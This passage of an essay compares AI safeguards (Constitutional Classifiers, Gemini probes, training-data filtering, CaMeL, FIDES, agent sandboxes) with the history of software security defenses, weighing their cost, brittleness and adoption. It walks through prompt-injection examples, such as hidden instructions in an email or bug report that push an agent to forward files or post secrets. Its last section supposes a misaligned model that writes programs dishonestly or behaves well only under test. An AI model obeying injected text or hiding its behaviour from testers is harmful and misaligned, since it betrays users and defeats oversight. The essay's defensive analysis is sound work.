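| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1%. The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, but the reduction is 29-fold relative to the previous system. A more efficient second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of 3 in the 40-fold reduction, so the cascade and the probe together account for a factor of roughly 13.

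The fall in refusals is also smaller than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares 0.38% with 0.05%, but the two rates come from different measurements. The table gives 0.073% for the previous system, which makes the drop about a third. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of needless refusals must be below 0.05%.

The evidence for better security is promising but limited. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

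Google has adopted probes too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work had informed probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, where they look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a full language model at over 10,000 times lower cost. In Google's cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is below a lower limit or above an upper one, and a language model decides the cases in between. When the language model handled 8% of requests, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

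Google's probes performed poorly on long prompts when they were trained on short ones. The probes averaged scores across the whole prompt, so a harmful sentence in a long document barely changed the result. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so Kramár and colleagues instead had the probe use its highest-scoring passages. This improved performance on long prompts but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

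Developers could also train the main model to detect harm. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues rejected this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* because it might affect the model's other abilities, complicate its training and make later fixes harder. Software companies avoided changing working code for similar reasons. A probe depends on the particular model it reads, but developers can use it without changing that model.

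### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter training data, using keyword lists or classifiers to remove documents that teach dangerous skills before training. The finished model needs no extra computation, but it may lose useful abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, points out that research on pathogens also helps people develop vaccines. A model may also work out dangerous knowledge by combining harmless facts. According to the Forum's report, developers rely more on safeguards they add after training than on filtering.

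Knowledge of cyberattacks likewise helps criminals, but security teams need it to defend their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all such material would make models far less useful for legitimate work in science, medicine and security.

Developers can't filter a finished model's training data without training it again. But they train new models often, so they can filter the data for the next one and leave the old one alone, much as Google used Rust for new Android code. Filtering also suits models whose weights, the numbers that determine their behavior, are public. Anyone who downloads such a model can choose not to run a classifier with it, but the effect of filtering is already in the weights. According to the Frontier Model Forum, however, further training can restore the missing knowledge.

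### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

AI agents are models that can use tools, for example to send email or change files. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares this to memory corruption, because in both cases the system does not strictly separate data from commands.

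CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, creates that boundary. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the total from Dana's latest invoice to the accounts department. CaMeL turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

```python
email = get_latest_email(sender="Dana")
total = quarantined_model("Find the invoice total", email)
send_email(to="accounts@example.com", body=total)
```

The system then works as follows:

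1. A "privileged" model writes the program. It sees the user's request but never the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a model, runs the program line by line.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the total. It can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value that record where it came from and who may read it. Because `total` comes from the email, it inherits the email's tags.
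5. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, the files stay put because the program has no line that forwards them. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return a wrong total. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that the tags address a related danger, in which the program takes the recipient's address from the email and an attacker has supplied a false one. The tags let the interpreter detect that the address is untrustworthy and ask the user.

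CaMeL's term for these tags is "capabilities", after the older hardware idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixed program as control-flow integrity for agents, since outside data can influence which existing branch the program takes but can't add a new one.

### What CaMeL costs

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that includes injected instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks.

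This protection burdens small models much more. In *CapLite*, Nakayama (2026) tested 15 models, most with between 1.7 and 12 billion weights, and found that the programs they wrote for CaMeL failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. Nakayama's own design, CapLite, used 17,100 tokens per task, 18% of CaMeL's total, so CaMeL used about 95,000. The undefended agent used more tokens than CapLite, so CaMeL used less than 5.6 times as many as the undefended agent. Even half that ratio would be far more overhead than industry has accepted in software.

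CapLite saves tokens by not asking a model to write a program or policy. It derives its rules from the tools' descriptions and allows an action only if the user's request names whoever or whatever the action affects. It would allow the invoice request if the user had typed the address, but not a request to reply to everyone who wrote that week. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded. On these small models, CapLite and CaMeL both completed less than 30% of tasks under attack.

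Three further costs concern compatibility and false alarms:

- Someone has to write and maintain the policies. If they are too cautious, the agent keeps asking for permission and users start to approve everything, as Coverity's customers stopped reading its warnings.
- Some tasks don't fit. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes bugs. It has to read a bug report before it can decide what to do, but a privileged model may not see the report. The paper's partial solution is to let through only simple values, such as numbers or a choice from a fixed list, which can't carry instructions.
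- The guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it doesn't automatically extend to agents that call other agents, just as one unprotected library could undo CFI in Android. Their repair keeps instructions and data in separate channels between agents, which reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to zero in their tests.

These drawbacks may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version completed only modestly fewer tasks with the strongest models, and the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models. The need to restrict what agents can do seems more lasting. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) summarizes another 2025 paper that describes six safer designs, including CaMeL's, all of which limit an agent's ability to carry out arbitrary tasks. Academic browsers of the 2000s also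 gave up some functionality for stronger separation, and users chose browsers on which every website worked.

### Agent defenses in products

McKerchar wrote in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a May 2026 article for the security company Sophos, that no version of CaMeL was ready for production and no mainstream agent product had adopted it. Peters-Gill and Nakayama were still testing it on benchmarks in October and November, and no major developer appears to have made it a default by then.

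A related design has gone further. Microsoft's FIDES also labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, but developers can add it to an existing agent without having a model write a program for each request. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that handles bug reports on a public website. Suppose a report contains a hidden instruction to post the contents of a secret file:

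1. FIDES labels the report untrusted and public as soon as the agent reads it.
2. The agent is fooled and opens the secret file, which has the label private.
3. Everything the agent does from then on counts as both untrusted and private.
4. The agent tries to post a public comment. The rule for that tool accepts only public information, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks the user.

This works even though the trick fooled the model. But developers have to label each source of data, and FIDES treats any tool they forget to label as trusted and public. Labels also spread, so one untrusted report makes the rest of the session untrusted, which can block harmless actions.

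Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental option in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub's Copilot command-line agent can also use FIDES, but only for some tools and only if someone turns on a hidden setting. This puts FIDES at the third stage of adoption, a shipped option that someone must turn on. Microsoft stores the labels in a part of each message that older software ignores, so labeled and unlabeled programs still work together. SoftBound kept its bounds in a separate table for the same reason.

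Sandboxes for agents are at a similar stage. McKerchar found that most agent products include a sandbox, but it is often off by default. A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent can reach, but it can't prevent misuse of the access the agent needs for its work.

### Formally verified and interpretable systems

The most ambitious proposals would change the model itself, so that developers could prove what it will do or read its reasoning directly from its structure. Williams-King and colleagues argue that such methods are essential wherever failure could be catastrophic. They compare training a finished model to refuse requests with adding security to the internet's routing system decades after its design, and cite memory-safe languages as the better precedent.

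NASA spent about $30 million a year, or $75 per line, on a 400,000-line program and got the error rate down to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, which is about 4 errors in the whole program. Ordinary professional code of that size would have between 6,000 and 20,000 errors.

AI has made such proofs easier to produce for ordinary software, as Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries showed. Nobody has done the same for a general-purpose language model. One obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. Memory safety has one, because a program either stays within an object's bounds or doesn't, but there is no comparable definition of a harmful answer. CaMeL avoids this difficulty by offering guarantees about an agent's actions, such as which tools it calls and with what data, rather than about the content of its text.

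Interpretable design is at an equally early stage. The probes in Claude and Gemini use the model's internal state, but developers add them to models that they didn't have to make interpretable. The probes detect a pattern associated with harmful requests without explaining how the model reached its answer.

### The methods compared

The table places each method by its costs and by how much of the existing system has to change. Placements that published figures don't settle are marked as judgments.

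| Method | Extra computation | Needless refusals or lost ability | What has to change | Use in 2026 | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | None once trained | Varies | The last part of training | Standard | Cheap mitigation (judgment) |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 points more refusals | Nothing in the model | Replaced by a cheaper version | Mitigation, but costly |
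| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 | About 1% | At most 0.05% of traffic | Nothing in the model | In production at Anthropic | Cheap mitigation |
| Probes in Gemini | Almost none for the probe | No public figure for live traffic | Nothing in the model | In production at Google | Cheap mitigation |
| Data filtering | None once trained | Loses some useful knowledge | The training data, so a new model | Some developers | Between the two (judgment) |
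| Agent sandbox | No figure | Blocks some legitimate work | The agent's surroundings | Mostly optional | Cheap mitigation (judgment) |
| FIDES | Some for each tool call | Extra requests for approval | Labels for every data source | Experimental option | Between the two (judgment) |
| CaMeL | Up to 5.6 times the tokens on small models | 77% of tasks completed instead of 84% | How the agent plans and acts | Research | Redesign |
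| Verified or interpretable models | Unknown | Unknown | The model itself | Proposals | Redesign (judgment) |

The 2026 classifiers and the Gemini probes have the lowest measured overhead of these methods, and their developers have put both into production. This fits the pattern from software but only weakly supports it, because Anthropic and Google wanted to use classifiers before the overhead was low and funded the research that reduced it, as Apple did with memory tagging. We also can't tell from the table whether CaMeL's overhead or the effort of rebuilding agents around it has mattered more for its adoption.

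### Whether cheap safeguards are too brittle

Unlike a stack canary, which makes an exact comparison, a classifier estimates a probability. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2024) warned AI safety researchers that work on defenses that rely on such estimates can stall. Over ten years, researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers about image classifiers that make mistakes after tiny changes to a picture, but they made little progress, and the best results hardly improved after 2020. Carlini described one defense, presented at a leading security conference, whose accuracy under attack turned out to be 5%.

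Carlini expected language models to be harder still. With images, researchers can define success and measure it automatically, and Carlini needed about two days to determine whether a defense worked. Nobody knew how to do that for a language model. Paying people to attack a model, as Anthropic did, is a partial answer, but it can show only that a particular group failed within a particular time. Google's results with attackers who adapt also support Carlini's warning.

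Brittleness reduces a safeguard's value more than it reduces the chance that companies will adopt it. Stack canaries, DEP and ASLR remained in widespread use even though attackers had defeated them many times. AI safeguards that are easy to add could spread in the same way and leave people too confident in them.

The value of a brittle safeguard depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Willison argues that detecting 99% of prompt injections is a failing grade, because attackers will search for the remaining 1% and one success can leak a company's secrets. A weapons project, by contrast, may need many correct answers in a row. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as Sharma and colleagues assumed, the chance of getting all the answers for ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the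 gaps from other sources, so the real protection is probably weaker.

### Who controls the defaults

Stack canaries reached the GCC compiler eight years after their invention because volunteers and several companies had to agree on the code. Anthropic and Google each control the model, the servers and the safeguards, so they can turn on a classifier for every user at once. This should make adoption faster than it was for most software defenses.

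However, controlling a product doesn't give a company a reason to add defenses to it. Google controlled both Android and the Pixel but left memory tagging optional. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons mainly protects people who aren't the developer's customers, and customers notice only the refusals. Anthropic developed its classifiers to meet commitments in its own safety policy, and it can change that policy.

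Agents are also less centralized than chat services. One company may make the model, another the agent, and dozens of others the tools the agent uses. FIDES needs labels from all of those tools, so it has much the same problem that CFI had with old libraries. The comparison with software therefore gives more reason to expect wide use of classifiers in chat services than to expect CaMeL or FIDES to become defaults soon.

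### When the model itself is the danger

In computer security, the attacker is outside the system, and the program has no aims of its own. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would be part of the system that the safeguards rely on. CaMeL, for example, protects the privileged model from hostile text but relies on that model to write the program honestly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) notes that CaMeL also assumes the user's request is trustworthy.

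Testing may also be less informative for AI models. Williams-King and colleagues point out that some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects that an analyst is running it on a simulated computer. A capable model could likewise behave well under test and differently in use. Fuzzing can find a buffer overflow because the bug occurs whether or not the program is being tested, but running more tests may not expose a model that recognizes them.

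Carlini gives a reason to keep the security approach even where there is no attacker: if someone trying to make a model misbehave can't do it, chance alone won't do it either. This is a good argument about accidents, but it is weaker for a misaligned model, which might have information about its own workings, or access to systems, that its testers lack.
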